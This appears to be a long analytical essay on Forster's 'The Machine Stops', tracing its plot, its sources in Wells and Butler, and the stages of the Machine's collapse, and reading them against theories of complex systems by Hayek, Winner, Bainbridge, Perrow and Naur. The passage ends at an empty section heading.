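# The collapse in E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops": a system nobody understands

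## The story of 1909 and the world it describes

*The Machine Stops* (1909) is a long short story by the English novelist E. M. Forster (1879–1970), and his only work of science fiction. It is set in a distant future where almost everyone lives underground, alone in a small room, and relies on one worldwide system, the Machine, for air, light, food, medicine, transport and communication. When the Machine breaks down, the people who depend on it die.

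The Oxford and Cambridge Review published the story in November 1909, between two of Forster's best-known novels, *A Room with a View* (1908) and *Howards End* (1910). Forster reprinted it in *The Eternal Moment, and Other Stories* (1928) and said in the preface that he wrote everything in the book before 1914. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Great Books*, critics mostly ignored the story for much of the twentieth century or treated it as a youthful folly. In 1962, the critic K. W. Gransden called it the longest and most tedious of Forster's stories. Its reputation has grown since the early 1990s. March-Russel recounts in *When the Machine Stops* that internet theorists began to read it then as a forecast of virtual reality and the World Wide Web.

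Vashti, who lectures on the history of music, lives beneath an island in the southern hemisphere. Her son Kuno lives on the other side of the earth and asks her to visit, because he has something to tell her that he will not say through the Machine. She makes the two-day journey by air-ship and hates it. Kuno tells her that he climbed to the surface without permission and was dragged back by the Mending Apparatus, the part of the Machine that repairs the rest. He says the authorities have threatened him with death. She thinks he is mad and goes home. Some years later, when he has moved to a room near hers, he warns her that the Machine is stopping, and she laughs at him. Small faults appear, then large ones. Nobody can repair them, because the Mending Apparatus has itself broken and no living person understands the whole Machine. Communication fails across the world, then light and air. Vashti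 and Kuno find each other among the dying in the tunnel outside her room, where he tells her that he has met people living on the surface and that they will carry on. An air-ship crashes into the city and kills them both.

### How the Machine's world runs

Every room is the same. Vashti's is six-sided, like a cell in a beehive, and contains an armchair and a reading-desk. Buttons and switches on the walls bring food, clothing, music, literature and a hot bath. A round plate that glows blue shows her the faces of the people she talks to, and she knows several thousand. When she falls ill, or pretends to, a medical apparatus that a doctor operates remotely drops from the ceiling, takes her temperature and gives her medicine. Kuno's room, half a world away, is identical, even in temperature. The sameness is satirical, but it also has a practical cause. Vashti would like a smaller bed, but beds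 are one size all over the world, and a second size would require vast alterations in the Machine. People seldom travel, since one place is exactly like another.

On each reading-desk lies the Book of the Machine, the one printed book still in ordinary use. It tells the owner which button to press for whatever she needs, and it also contains timetables and laws. Vashti finds the air-ship departures on page 1367, and the rule that parents' duties end at the moment of birth is on a page with a nine-digit number. The Book is a manual for users, and Forster never shows anyone repairing anything with it. It also contains an error, because it gives the official exits as the only way to the surface and Kuno has found another. Vashti kisses her copy three times when she is alone, even before people begin to worship the Machine openly later in the story.

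The Central Committee publishes the Book and announces changes in the way people live. It accepts no personal complaints, so anyone with a complaint about a fault has to take it to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises to forward it. Neither these committees nor the others, which include one for the beds, govern in the usual sense. The Central Committee announced the great changes of the period, but Forster warns against crediting it with them, because it was giving way to a pressure "which came no one knew whither". The story has no tyrant, and the people who suspect a hidden usurper when the beds fail are wrong.

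Control over life and death is nonetheless nearly total. Public nurseries raise the children. Each newborn is examined, and those likely to grow strong are killed, on the reasoning that an athlete would be unhappy underground. The Committee has refused Kuno's application to become a father because it does not consider his type worth continuing. People may request Euthanasia, but it is granted only if deaths would not exceed births.

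The penalty for serious disobedience is Homelessness, or expulsion to the surface, where the air kills. After a Great Rebellion, the authorities left the bones of the expelled around the vomitories, the great shafts through which air-ships leave the cities, as a lesson. At the start of the story, people can still visit the surface legally with an Egression-permit and a respirator. Kuno's offence is that he went without the permit, by a way of his own, a phrase Vashti finds so strange that he has to repeat it.

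Vashti and Kuno disagree more about what the Machine is than about facts. Vashti believes civilised life depends on it and considers criticism of it bad manners. She insists that she worships nothing and that the Machine has done away with superstition. Kuno reminds her that men made it: "Great men, but men." His rebellion begins with exercise. He paces the railway platform outside his room until he regains a physical sense of "near" and "far", then trains his arms until he can hold a pillow outstretched for minutes at a time. Everyone else has become so weak that this counts as a feat. When a passenger drops his Book on the gangway of Vashti's air-ship, the floor does not lift it back to him as it would in a room, so he leaves it there and feels the muscles of his arm to see how they failed him.

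### The Mending Apparatus in working order

Forster names the second part after the Mending Apparatus and shows it at work there long before it fails. Kuno reasons that the city's builders must have breathed outside air and needed ventilation shafts. In a railway tunnel on the topmost level he finds a gap in the tiles, widens it, and climbs an old metal ladder in the dark until his head strikes a stopper about eight feet across. He jumps for a handle at its centre. His weight turns it, and the pressure of the air below blows the stopper out of the ground with Kuno holding on. He lands in a grassy hollow in Wessex, in the south of England, bleeding from the nose and ears, beside a jet of artificial air strong enough to hold his respirator aloft. The air collects in the hollow and keeps him alive, and towards evening he climbs high enough to see the hills.

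Around sunset the fountain of air weakens and the respirator drops to the ground. Kuno realizes too late that the Apparatus has started its repair at the bottom, closing the hole in the tunnel and cutting off the shaft's air supply. The Apparatus then clears the surface. Kuno hears a scraping in the depths and finds that the respirator has gone. A long white worm comes out of the shaft and winds round his ankle, and soon the whole hollow is full of worms. They strip it of everything movable, including brushwood and bundles of fern, and drag it all underground with Kuno. The stopper closes behind them. He wakes in his room, where his friends are calling to ask whether he has had any new ideas.

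The repair is impressive engineering. Within a day, the Apparatus finds a breach at the far end of a disused shaft, seals it, removes the debris and restores the stopper. This closes the only way out that Kuno has found. Nobody in the scene gives the Apparatus an order. Vashti assumes that someone must have seen her son on the surface and reported him to the Central Committee, but he tells her that it happened quite otherwise. The Apparatus puts back whatever has changed, and it treats a man as one more loose object. Kuno also tells his mother that a woman who lived on the surface came when he called for help, and a worm pierced her throat, whereas he came home alive. Perhaps the Apparatus keeps what belongs to the Machine and destroys what does not. But Kuno is the only witness, he was fighting for his life, and he finished the journey unconscious. The scene does show that the Apparatus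 can restore the Machine to its previous state without anyone having asked whether that state was good.

The Machine's service is so good that people expect every fault to be fixed immediately. In the third part, when a fault in her music goes unrepaired, Vashti protests that "Things are always put right at once," and until then this has apparently been true. People no longer mend things themselves. During Vashti's flight, a blind in her cabin flies up and lets in the sunrise, which horrifies her. The attendant is horrified too, but repairing the blind is not her job, so she suggests that Vashti move to another cabin.

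### Wells and Butler

In the preface to his collected stories of 1947, Forster described "The Machine Stops" as a reaction to "one of the earlier heavens of H. G. Wells", whose books had made him the best-known English prophet of a scientific future. Kohn (1996), in *The Machine Stops*, quotes the remark in a stronger form, as "a counterblast". Forster did not say which heaven he meant, and critics have disagreed about it since.

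Most of the evidence favours *A Modern Utopia*, which the Fortnightly Review serialised in 1904 and 1905. Classics of Science Fiction's *When did E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" become science fiction* (2020) treats the story as a reply to that book, with Wells promoting scientific socialism and Forster protesting against it. Flaherty (2020), in *'The Machine Stops'*, goes further and argues that Forster answered Wells's utopia at almost every level. The dates fit, and so does the word "heaven", because Wells meant the book to describe a desirable world. Details also match. Wells's traveller sleeps in a room with no fireplace and a window that does not open, where a fan draws out the air and a short notice explains the heating switches on the wall. Wells's world state sets conditions for parenthood and keeps an index of everyone on earth in or near Paris; Forster puts the Machine's central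 power station in France. Forster reverses one feature of Wells's world, where citizens travel constantly and for pleasure.

*The Time Machine* (1895) has the closer imagery. Its traveller reaches a far future in which the human race has split in two. The Eloi live on the surface and are small, pretty and feeble, because their ancestors lost strength and curiosity once comfort had removed the need for either. The pale Morlocks tend machinery below ground. The traveller climbs down a ventilation shaft on metal rungs to find them, while Kuno climbs up one and meets white creatures that come out of it after him. Wells already has the idea on which Forster builds his society, that security makes people weak. But the word "heaven" fits the book poorly, since the traveller takes the Eloi's world for a golden age only until he learns that the Morlocks eat them. The word "earlier" doesn't settle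 the matter either, because by 1947 it could cover anything Wells had written before the First World War.

Glenn (2019), in *Best 1909 Adventures (7)*, proposes a third book, *When the Sleeper Wakes* (1899), because of its layered city and vast rail network. The setting is certainly close to Forster's, but its London is an oligarchy whose workers rise against it, so it is even less of a heaven than the world of the Eloi. *A Modern Utopia* is the most likely target of Forster's remark, though he may have used images from Wells's darker books to attack it.

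Forster also owed a debt to Samuel Butler (1835–1902), whose satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that has destroyed its own machines. Three chapters present "The Book of the Machines", the treatise that persuaded the Erewhonians to do so. The Open University's database of reading experiences records that Forster read *Erewhon* in Germany in April 1905, four years before his story came out. He later chose the novel for a radio talk on books that had influenced him, according to *Samuel Butler* in the London Review of Books.

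Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, describe how Butler's argument developed. Butler argues that machines improve far faster than animals or plants do, and that they already help make other machines. People speed this up because anyone who builds a better machine profits, so each generation spends more labour on improving machines and, in effect, breeding them. Butler compares the machines to parasites that live on the human preference for material over spiritual interests. As machines do more of the work, strength matters less to survival, and he fears that the human body might end up "purely rudimentary". According to the treatise, humanity would be extinct within six weeks if it lost every machine at once, together with the knowledge of how to make new ones. Its author concludes that people should get rid of as many machines as they can while they are still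 able to.

Much of this reappears in Forster. Vashti, toothless, hairless and barely able to walk, has the body that Butler predicted. Kuno's complaint that people now exist only as blood corpuscles in the Machine's arteries resembles a passage in *Erewhon* that compares the crowds in a city's streets to corpuscles in its veins. The two writers differ on repair. In "Darwin among the Machines", a letter published in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, Butler reasoned that machines would treat their human servants well for as long as they needed people to feed them, mend them and produce their offspring. Forster's Machine mends itself, and Taylor and Dorin count the Mending Apparatus among the early images of a self-maintaining machine. Kuno believes that the Machine still needs people for something and would otherwise let them die, but it no longer needs them to know how to repair it.

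## How the Machine fails, stage by stage

The third part of the story covers the years after Kuno's capture and begins with changes that hardly anyone regards as a loss. The authorities abolish respirators, and with them the motors that carried visitors across the surface. A few lecturers complain that they can no longer see what they lecture about, but they give in when they find that a lecture on the sea is just as well received when they assemble it from older lectures. One of the most advanced lecturers warns his audience against first-hand ideas altogether. He says that anyone who wants to understand the French Revolution should learn what he thinks about a chain of eight earlier minds, each reporting on the next, and the audience applauds loudly. Nobody mentions that a respirator was also the only means of surviving outside if the city's air failed, and at the end of the story people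 in the dark tunnels scream for them.

The other change is open worship. New editions of the Book of the Machine, the user manual, begin with a hymn of praise, followed by a system of prayer. Some believers pray to the lifts or to the Mending Apparatus and ask them to intercede with the Machine as a whole. In theory the Machine is still a human tool, but anyone who rejects the minimum creed risks Homelessness. People may still complain about a particular fault, but they cannot suggest that the Machine itself might fail. Vashti says that idea would be impious if it were not mad.

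Forster then explains who looks after all this. People serve the Machine with "increased efficiency and decreased intelligence". The better a man knows his own duties, the less he understands his neighbour's, and nobody in the world understands the whole. The "master brains" who once did are dead. They left full directions, but each of their successors has mastered only a portion, so nobody can trace a fault that begins in one part of the Machine and shows up in another. These directions are apparently separate from the Book, and the story never mentions them again.

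The first two parts contain early signs of the same condition. The air-ship attendant may not mend a blind, since she knows only her own duties. In the railway tunnel, the mortar has rotted around the gap that Kuno finds, and the gap is still there when he comes back after days of training. The Mending Apparatus closes it only once air is escaping. Even at its best, then, it may have responded to breaches and overlooked slow decay, although a single hole is thin evidence. People had also long since settled for "good enough", and nobody minds that the blue plates do not transmit nuances of expression. After their racing aeroplanes failed to outrun the sun, scientists had also grown timid and attempted only problems they were certain of solving.

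### From the music to the beds

Kuno next calls his mother with his warning, when the only trouble her friend can think of is with the music. Readers learn much later, after the beds fail, that the Mending Apparatus is broken. Plot summaries often change this order. Flaherty, for instance, places the warning after the beds have failed, and others have the Mending Apparatus break before Kuno speaks.

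By the time Kuno calls, Vashti has already complained about gasping sighs, like those of someone in pain, that are spoiling her symphonies. The authorities referred her to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promised a remedy shortly. Kuno's call annoys her into complaining again, and this time she threatens to go to the Central Committee. But the Central Committee takes no personal complaints, so she has to complain through the Mending Apparatus committee itself, which will forward her complaint "in its turn". She asks whether others have complained, but the question is "unmechanical" and the Committee refuses to answer it.

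The procedure also keeps people who complain from learning about one another. Vashti concludes that no woman was ever so unfortunate. A friend of hers hears a slight jarring noise, cannot tell whether it comes from the wall or from inside the head, and is waiting for an answer to a similar complaint. Between them they have evidence of two faults in one system, but each treats the trouble as private. Brincker (2026), in *Thinking Through the Dream of Automation*, argues that the harms in a world like this come from losing the conditions, including social ones, that help people make sense of mediated experience, rather than from automation itself. The friend's noise fits that argument, because a neighbour in the same room could have quickly confirmed whether it was real.

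Over time, Vashti comes to hear the sigh as part of the melody. The artificial fruit goes mouldy, the bath water begins to stink, and the poetry machine produces defective rhymes. People complain bitterly about each defect at first, then accept it and forget it, much as in the process that the sociologist Diane Vaughan later called the normalization of deviance. Forster blames human tissues that have become so subservient that they adapt to whatever the Machine does. If people therefore complain only about new defects, the number of complaints can fall while defects accumulate, and a committee that judged the Machine by incoming complaints would think it was recovering.

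Then, all over the world, the beds fail to appear when their owners summon them. The narrator admits that this may seem ludicrous, but says that "from it we may date the collapse of humanity". People cannot get used to going without sleep as they can to a sigh in a symphony. The fault also affects everyone, so nobody can mistake it for private bad luck. The committee responsible for the beds refers complainants to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises as usual to forward their complaints, but this time the discontent grows. People first blame an imaginary person, who they say is meddling with the Machine to make himself king, and they want him expelled.

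### From the admission to the silence

The Committee of the Mending Apparatus calms the panic by confessing that the Apparatus itself needs repair. Forster does not say how long this has been true. Vashti believes that things are always put right at once, which suggests that the spoiled music was already a symptom of the fault. If so, the Committee had been promising repairs that the Apparatus could not carry out, whether or not its members knew it. Forster never shows or identifies them.

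People welcome the admission that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair, though it ought to alarm them. The lecturer on the French Revolution says the Apparatus has treated everyone so well that they will sympathize with it and wait patiently for its recovery. Meanwhile they will do without beds and other little wants, as he is sure the Machine would wish. His audience applauds from thousands of miles away, and nobody asks who will do the repair. Only the old and the sick are ungrateful, because of rumors that Euthanasia is also out of order and that pain has returned.

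Next the light dims until Vashti can scarcely see across her room, and the air turns foul. Conditions later improve, for reasons the story does not give, but the light never regains its old brightness. People talk of emergency measures and a provisional dictatorship. The inhabitants of Sumatra are asked to familiarize themselves with the workings of the central power station, which is in France. This is the only attempt in the story to teach people how the Machine works, and it comes after the repair system has failed and is directed at people far from the station. Most people pray to their Books. Rumours spread that the Apparatus is almost mended, or that new "nerve-centres" are evolving that will do its work even better.

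The communication system then breaks down everywhere at once, without warning. Vashti is lecturing, and notices only that the applause has stopped. She calls one friend after another, and when none of them answers, she supposes that they are asleep. Until now the Machine has kept people in touch, even if they used the connection to praise their own decline. Then the hum that she has heard since birth stops as well, and the silence kills many thousands of people outright.

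Vashti stumbles forward and presses the button that opens her door. It opens because it works on a simple hinge of its own, unconnected to the failing power station in France, but she thinks someone has mended the Machine. Almost nothing else around her is independent in this way, and the story anticipates what the sociologist Charles Perrow later called tight coupling. Outside is a tunnel full of people fighting, gasping and trying to summon trains that do not come, so she closes the door again and waits.

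The medical apparatus ruptures and hangs from the ceiling, the floor throws Vashti from her chair, and the light and then the air begin to fail. She kisses the Book and strikes button after button until she hits the door switch by chance, gets out and finds Kuno. An air-ship then kills them both. The air-ship service had been flying almost empty for years because it was easier to keep up than to stop.

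### Parts, reporting and repair

The collapse combines failures of parts, reporting and repair. Parts fail throughout, affecting the music, the fruit, the water and the beds. Parts must have failed before, or the Machine would not have needed a Mending Apparatus. Reporting fails when complaints go round in a circle and people then stop making them. This hides the trouble but may not have caused it. The Apparatus pursued Kuno without anyone's complaint, so it could evidently find at least some faults itself when it was in good condition. The failure of repair is decisive because it makes every ordinary breakdown permanent.

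Some arithmetic shows how this could produce a long period of good service followed by a rapid collapse. The numbers are illustrative, since Forster gives none. Suppose 100 faults occur in the Machine every day, and the Mending Apparatus can repair 120 a day when all of it works. If only a share *w* of it works, it can repair 120 × *w* a day, so it keeps up as long as *w* is at least 100/120, or about 83%. At 90% it can repair 108 faults a day, and users notice nothing wrong. At 80% it can repair 96, and four faults a day go unrepaired.

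If the share stays at 80%, the backlog grows by four faults every day. But the Apparatus is part of the Machine, so some of the unrepaired faults will be in the Apparatus itself. Suppose that every 100 faults in the backlog disable another one percent of the Apparatus. The growing backlog then reduces the capacity for repair, which makes the backlog grow faster.

| Day | Backlog if the working share stays at 80% | Backlog if unrepaired faults also disable the Apparatus | Working share in the latter case |
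|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| 100 | 400 | about 770 | 72% |
| 200 | 800 | about 3,290 | 47% |
| 250 | 1,000 | about 6,240 | 18% |

The Apparatus loses eight percentage points in the first hundred days, twenty-five in the next hundred, and stops altogether around day 270, though faults never become more frequent. This outcome depends on the assumption that faults in the Apparatus wait in the queue with all the others. If it repaired itself first, it could get back above 83% and clear the backlog. But someone would have to know which faults were in the Apparatus and give them priority, and the only rule of priority anyone states in the story is that complaints go forward in turn. The model leaves out the temporary improvement in the light and air. It also does not reproduce the sudden end of communication, which looks more like the loss of one component that everything else relied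 on.

### Accounts of the cause

Forster does not say which fault came first. Kuno says he knows the signs but does not list them, and the narrator says only that the troubles began quietly, long before Vashti was aware of them. Kuno's escape is not the cause, since the Machine ran for years after the Apparatus had repaired the damage. Titi (2025), in *The Machine Must Be Stopped*, attributes the breakdown to "wear and tear" rather than to anything Kuno did. The rotted mortar supports this. But wear is constant, so unless the Apparatus wore out too, wear cannot explain why faults began to go unrepaired.

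Another possible cause is the exhaustion of natural resources. Directly after the passage on the master brains, Forster writes that humanity had exploited the riches of nature too far. An earlier passage mentions forests that people had destroyed for newspaper pulp. A fuel shortage could dim the lights and would fit the slow failure of the power station. Yet no later scene mentions a shortage, and no committee offers one as an excuse. Exhausted resources may have contributed, but very little in the text supports this.

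The same passage blames the desire for comfort, and the story offers much more evidence for this. Berger, in *The Horror of Direct Experience*, reads the ending as a warning about what people have done to their bodies, and the text says explicitly that Vashti and Kuno weep chiefly for "the sin against the body". This is plainly Forster's own moral judgement on the society, but it explains less about the breakdown. Weak muscles help to explain why people could do so little once the beds stopped appearing, but not why the beds stopped.

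The management scholars Lindebaum, Vesa and den Hond (2020) use the story to examine decisions made by algorithm in *Insights from "The Machine Stops" to Better Understand Rational Assumptions*. They draw on the sociologist Max Weber's distinction between formal and substantive rationality. Formal rationality, as *The ghost in the machine, or the ghost in organizational theory?* (Lindebaum and Ashraf, 2024) restates it, means calculating the means to an end and applying abstract rules "without regard to persons", while substantive rationality judges by values. In the 2020 essay, Vashti stands for formal rationality and Kuno for the capacity for substantive rationality. According to *Learning to Love the Bot* (Kahn, 2019), Lindebaum described the danger to a journalist as "the end of choice", in which people give away their autonomy until they follow the algorithm blindly.

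The complaint procedure is the best evidence for this reading, because every reply Vashti receives follows the rules and nothing gets mended. The single size of bed and the quota on Euthanasia also support it. Vashti fits it less well. She kisses her Book in secret, she still loves her children, as Titi points out, and she crosses the world to see Kuno although she thinks she cannot spare the time. The reading also doesn't explain why repair fails, because an organization governed by rules could have a rule that somebody must study the whole Machine.

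Seele (2021), in *The Long Shadow of Fatalism*, considers the essay's theme secondary and made prominent only by recent technology, though he does not try to refute the essay. Forster's Machine has pneumatic post and could be entirely analogue. Seele thinks the story's real subject is the gradual disintegration of an advanced society, with failing technology as the catalyst. He reads the present tense of the story's title as describing a process that begins long before the final halt. He connects this process with Europe between 1906 and 1909, listing inventions such as the Model T and long-distance radio alongside revolts, the Bosnian crisis and the financial panic of 1907. He suggests that Forster combined the inventions and the upheavals in the Machine. Seele calls his list selective and does not claim that the events in it are causally related.

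The story supports Seele's account of a gradual decline even more strongly than he argues. He quotes the dimming of the light as the first indication that the Machine is stopping, but the music, the fruit, the bath water and the beds have all failed before it. His claim of social decline is harder to support. The narrator does say that humanity was sinking into decadence, but the society holds together remarkably well while its equipment fails. People applaud the news that the Mending Apparatus is broken, and general panic comes only after the light has dimmed. The closest the story comes to pre-war Europe is a remark that the Central Committee no more caused the great changes than kings had caused the wars of the imperialistic period. That fits Seele's idea of a collapse without a culprit, but it does not refer to any event on his list.

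Wear, scarcity, comfort and obedience to rules can each account for part of the decline. The decline is final because the master brains are gone, and nobody left can take over from the Mending Apparatus when it fails. Forster does not say whether the master brains' complete directions could have saved the Machine, and no one in the story tries to follow them. Perhaps the workers could have pieced their portions together if they had ever met, or perhaps the directions assumed knowledge that only the master brains had.

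## Theories of systems that nobody understands, 1945 to 1996

Nobody in Forster's story understands the Machine as a whole, and he treats this ignorance as a fatal weakness. Two defenders of free markets later described the same kind of ignorance as normal and even useful. If they are right, such ignorance is not enough to bring a society down, and the Machine must have lacked something else.

### Markets without a master mind

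Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued against central planning of the economy. Much of the knowledge needed to run an economy, he wrote, exists only in scattered pieces, such as which machine is standing idle or which ship has room for more cargo. These facts change from day to day and are lost when officials add them up into statistics, so no central board could collect them and act on them in time. Prices let people coordinate without such a board. In Hayek's main example, tin becomes more expensive because a source of supply has closed or somebody has found a profitable new use for the metal. Its users then economize without having to know why the price rose. Some switch to substitutes, which become scarcer in turn, so the users of those substitutes economize too. Nobody surveys the whole market, but it works because people's "limited individual fields of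 vision sufficiently overlap".

Leonard Read turned this argument into an essay narrated by a pencil, *I, Pencil* (1958). According to Read, nobody on earth knows how to make a pencil, although American factories produced about one and a half billion a year. The cedar came from California and Oregon, the graphite from Ceylon, the clay from Mississippi and the pumice in the eraser from Italy. Thousands of other people made the saws and ships, and grew the coffee that the loggers drank. No "master mind" directed them. The phrase is close to Forster's "master brains", but neither Read nor Hayek mentions the story, and the resemblance is probably a coincidence.

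Somebody knows how to do each step in making a pencil, but nobody knows how to do them all, and Read's point is that nobody needs to. Forster's narrator complains that no one understands the whole Machine, which is equally true of pencils. But the problem in the story becomes worse, because once the Mending Apparatus breaks, nobody turns up who can repair even that one part. Although a society can manage without a person who knows everything, it can't manage for long if nobody knows how to do a job on which all the others depend.

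Markets also spread news of trouble in a form that makes people act. When tin becomes scarce, its users pay more and change what they do. When Vashti's music goes wrong, her complaint goes to a committee and changes nobody's behaviour, and she cannot switch to another supplier. Hayek attributes the steady flow of goods to constant small adjustments, including "B stepping in at once when A fails to deliver", but nobody can step in when the Machine fails. Hayek also wants decisions left to the "man on the spot". The attendant on Vashti's air-ship is there when the blind flies up, but mending it is not her job. He adds that even a highly mechanized factory relies on the surrounding economy for its roof tiles and stationery. The Machine has replaced the economy around it, so it has no outside supplier.

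The Machine only partly fits the central planning that Hayek attacked. The planners he described would gather knowledge at the centre and use it to issue orders. Forster's Central Committee has no such knowledge and mostly yields to events. The Machine combines a single supplier with scattered knowledge, and has neither prices nor anything else to bring that knowledge together.

Hayek's answer has a limit, because a market works well when nobody understands the whole system but less well when one essential skill is lost. A high price gives people a reason to learn a scarce skill, but it doesn't give them a way to learn it in time if the last expert has died. And a part wearing out inside a working machine may not affect any price until it breaks.

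### Faith in what other people can repair

The political theorist Langdon Winner did know the story. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), he calls it a classic and uses it to illustrate a "pathological dependence" that drains people of activity and spirit. He misdates it to the late 1920s, perhaps because Forster's collection came out in 1928, and so praises Forster for resisting a fashion of that decade. He also describes the Machine as perfect and doesn't mention its breakdown. He discusses the story in his first chapter but doesn't return to Forster in the seventh, where he sets out his theory of complexity. Forster clearly gave Winner an image of dependence, but the citation does not show that Forster shaped the theory.

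Winner calls the condition in that theory "manifest social complexity". Technology advances by taking the world apart and reassembling it in more productive ways. The public gets the finished product, while the knowledge behind it stays with specialists. Most people therefore cannot design, build or repair the things they depend on, and have to trust that somebody else can. Winner calls this way of understanding "basically religious rather than scientific". His theory explains the worship in Forster's third part better than the other theories do, because praying to the Mending Apparatus is an extreme version of the trust most people place in whoever maintains the water supply.

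Winner also replies to the market argument, in the version made by the political scientist Charles Lindblom. Lindblom held that government agencies can safely ignore the whole if they change things in small steps, because another agency will protect any interest that one neglects. Winner asks what happens when change is too fast or the system too complex for this. He points to modern cities, where technical improvements cause about as many problems as they solve. He asserts this more than he demonstrates it, and gives no test for telling when a system has passed the safe limit. But Forster's story closely fits his observation that complexity seems harmless as long as everything works, and that when things go wrong "one scarcely knows where to begin".

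Hayek approvingly quotes the philosopher Alfred Whitehead's remark that civilization advances by increasing the number of important things people can do without thinking about them. Winner saw the same development and disliked it. *Technology Is A License To Forget* reprints a passage in which he argues that the whole point of an invention is to have the thing without learning or building it again. Both descriptions fit Vashti and her buttons. Her forgetting is harmless only if someone else remembers how the Machine works, and in her world nobody does.

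One of Winner's examples is the German mobilization of August 1914. A single army corps needed 6,010 railway cars in 140 trains, and there were forty corps. When Kaiser Wilhelm wanted to halt the attack in the west, his chief of staff told him that it could not be done. The Kaiser knew how to start the mobilization but not how to redirect it. Winner concedes that, on the historian Barbara Tuchman's evidence, a halt was possible, so part of the obstacle was what the Kaiser believed. Forster's air-ships, which keep flying almost empty and which nobody stops, are a smaller example of the same problem.

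Winner also borrows the medical term "apraxia" for a system that stops completely when one important link fails, citing the 1965 blackout on the American East Coast as an example. The term fits the Machine's last hours well. But he worries mainly that people lose the power to direct their own lives, and he would presumably have considered the Machine a failure even if it had run forever.

### Operators without practice

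Winner's specialists know their own work, but Lisanne Bainbridge showed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) how automation can take away even that knowledge. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about industrial process plants and aircraft cockpits, and does not mention Forster. She argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest. The operator watches the equipment and takes over when something goes wrong, which is when the work is hardest. Experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while beginners make it swing back and forth around the target. But skill fades without use, and after a long spell of only watching, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner.

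The first people to supervise automated plants had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge feared that the plants depended on skills that later operators could not be expected to have. Classroom teaching would not supply those skills, because in her account this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback. Forster's master brains are likewise followed by successors who understand less of the Machine. When the authorities ask the inhabitants of Sumatra to familiarize themselves with a power station in France, the inhabitants have no chance to use the station or get feedback from it.

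Bainbridge also noticed that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure. A controller that corrects for a developing fault keeps the readings normal until it can no longer compensate, and by then the process may be out of control. She advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously". The Mending Apparatus could have camouflaged its own decline on a much larger scale for as long as it had spare capacity, and the first symptom Vashti notices is a sigh in a symphony.

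She suggested that operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, operators should learn general strategies rather than set responses. Written procedures cannot cover every case, and she found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. The most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. For the Machine, that would have meant training people hardest while things were still "always put right at once".

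Lack of practice explains why no one in the Machine is able to mend the Apparatus, but her theory doesn't explain why no one has the duty to mend it. It describes process plants, where somebody has the job of taking over.

### Small failures that combine

The sociologist Charles Perrow was less confident that better training would help. He published his theory in *Normal Accidents* in 1984, after studying the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. In a later summary, *Accidents, Normal*, he counts four failures behind the accident. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone, but together the failures interacted in a way that no designer had foreseen. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following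 their training. More than half of the core melted, and the rest might have melted too without the insight of somebody who arrived about two hours into the accident.

Perrow explains such accidents by two properties. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect one another in unexpected ways, as they can in a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another. A tightly coupled system has little slack and few substitutes, so a failure spreads before anyone can isolate it. A system with both properties will eventually have an accident that nobody could have predicted. Perrow calls such an accident "normal" because it is inherent in the system, even if it is rare.

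| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, aircraft |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing | Universities |

He also describes a dilemma over who should be in charge. Tight coupling requires fast decisions from the centre, while complex interactions require decisions by the people closest to the equipment, because only they can work out what is happening. An organization can hardly do both. The Machine does neither, since its centre refuses complaints and its local staff have no authority.

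Forster's remark that nobody can trace a fault from one part of the Machine to another describes complex interaction, and tight coupling explains why the end comes so fast. But most of the collapse is slow, and its causes are fairly clear. Perrow distinguishes system accidents, which he also calls normal accidents, from the far more common and preventable failures of single components. Bad music, stinking bath water and missing beds look like component failures that nobody repaired, so by his distinction most of the collapse is not a normal accident. There is no sign that Perrow had Forster in mind, or that Naur and Vaughan did when they developed their later theories.

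### What the directions leave out

Peter Naur's *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) gives a reason to doubt that the master brains' full directions could have saved the Machine. Naur, a Danish computer scientist, argued that the real product of programming is the understanding programmers build in their minds, and that the program text and its documents are secondary. He called this understanding a theory, in a sense he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. People who have a theory of something can do it well, and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

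His main example is a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a computer. One group had written a good one, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. The first group gave them the annotated program, extensive notes on its design, and personal advice. Although the second group was highly motivated, several of its major proposals ignored facilities described at length in the documents and instead added patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. The first group spotted these mistakes instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Later, other programmers took over the new compiler without the first group's guidance. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

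Naur thinks better writing would not stop documents from failing in this way. A programmer who has the theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the world outside it, why it is the way it is, and how best to change it. All three abilities depend on seeing that a new situation resembles an old one. He argues that no list of rules can fully capture such resemblances, just as none can capture the likeness between two faces.

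*Programming as theory building* quotes a passage in which Naur says that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. A dead program may keep running and producing useful results. Its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. On this definition, the Machine died with the master brains, long before it stopped. Naur also held that reviving a program from its documents alone is strictly impossible, so the full directions the master brains left would not have helped even a reader who had mastered every portion.

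That conclusion is stronger than his evidence, which comes from a few cases in his own experience and that of people he knew. The second group did get its compiler working, with help. Naur is also mainly concerned with changing programs, whereas the Machine only needs restoring to its earlier state, which may require less understanding. His other case does concern faults, however. Programmers who had worked for years on a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production diagnosed its faults. They relied almost entirely on what they already knew and on the annotated program, and could not think of any other document that would help them. Customers' own programmers, who had the documents and full guidance, regularly ran into difficulties that the experienced group easily resolved.

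### Reliable organizations and accepted warnings

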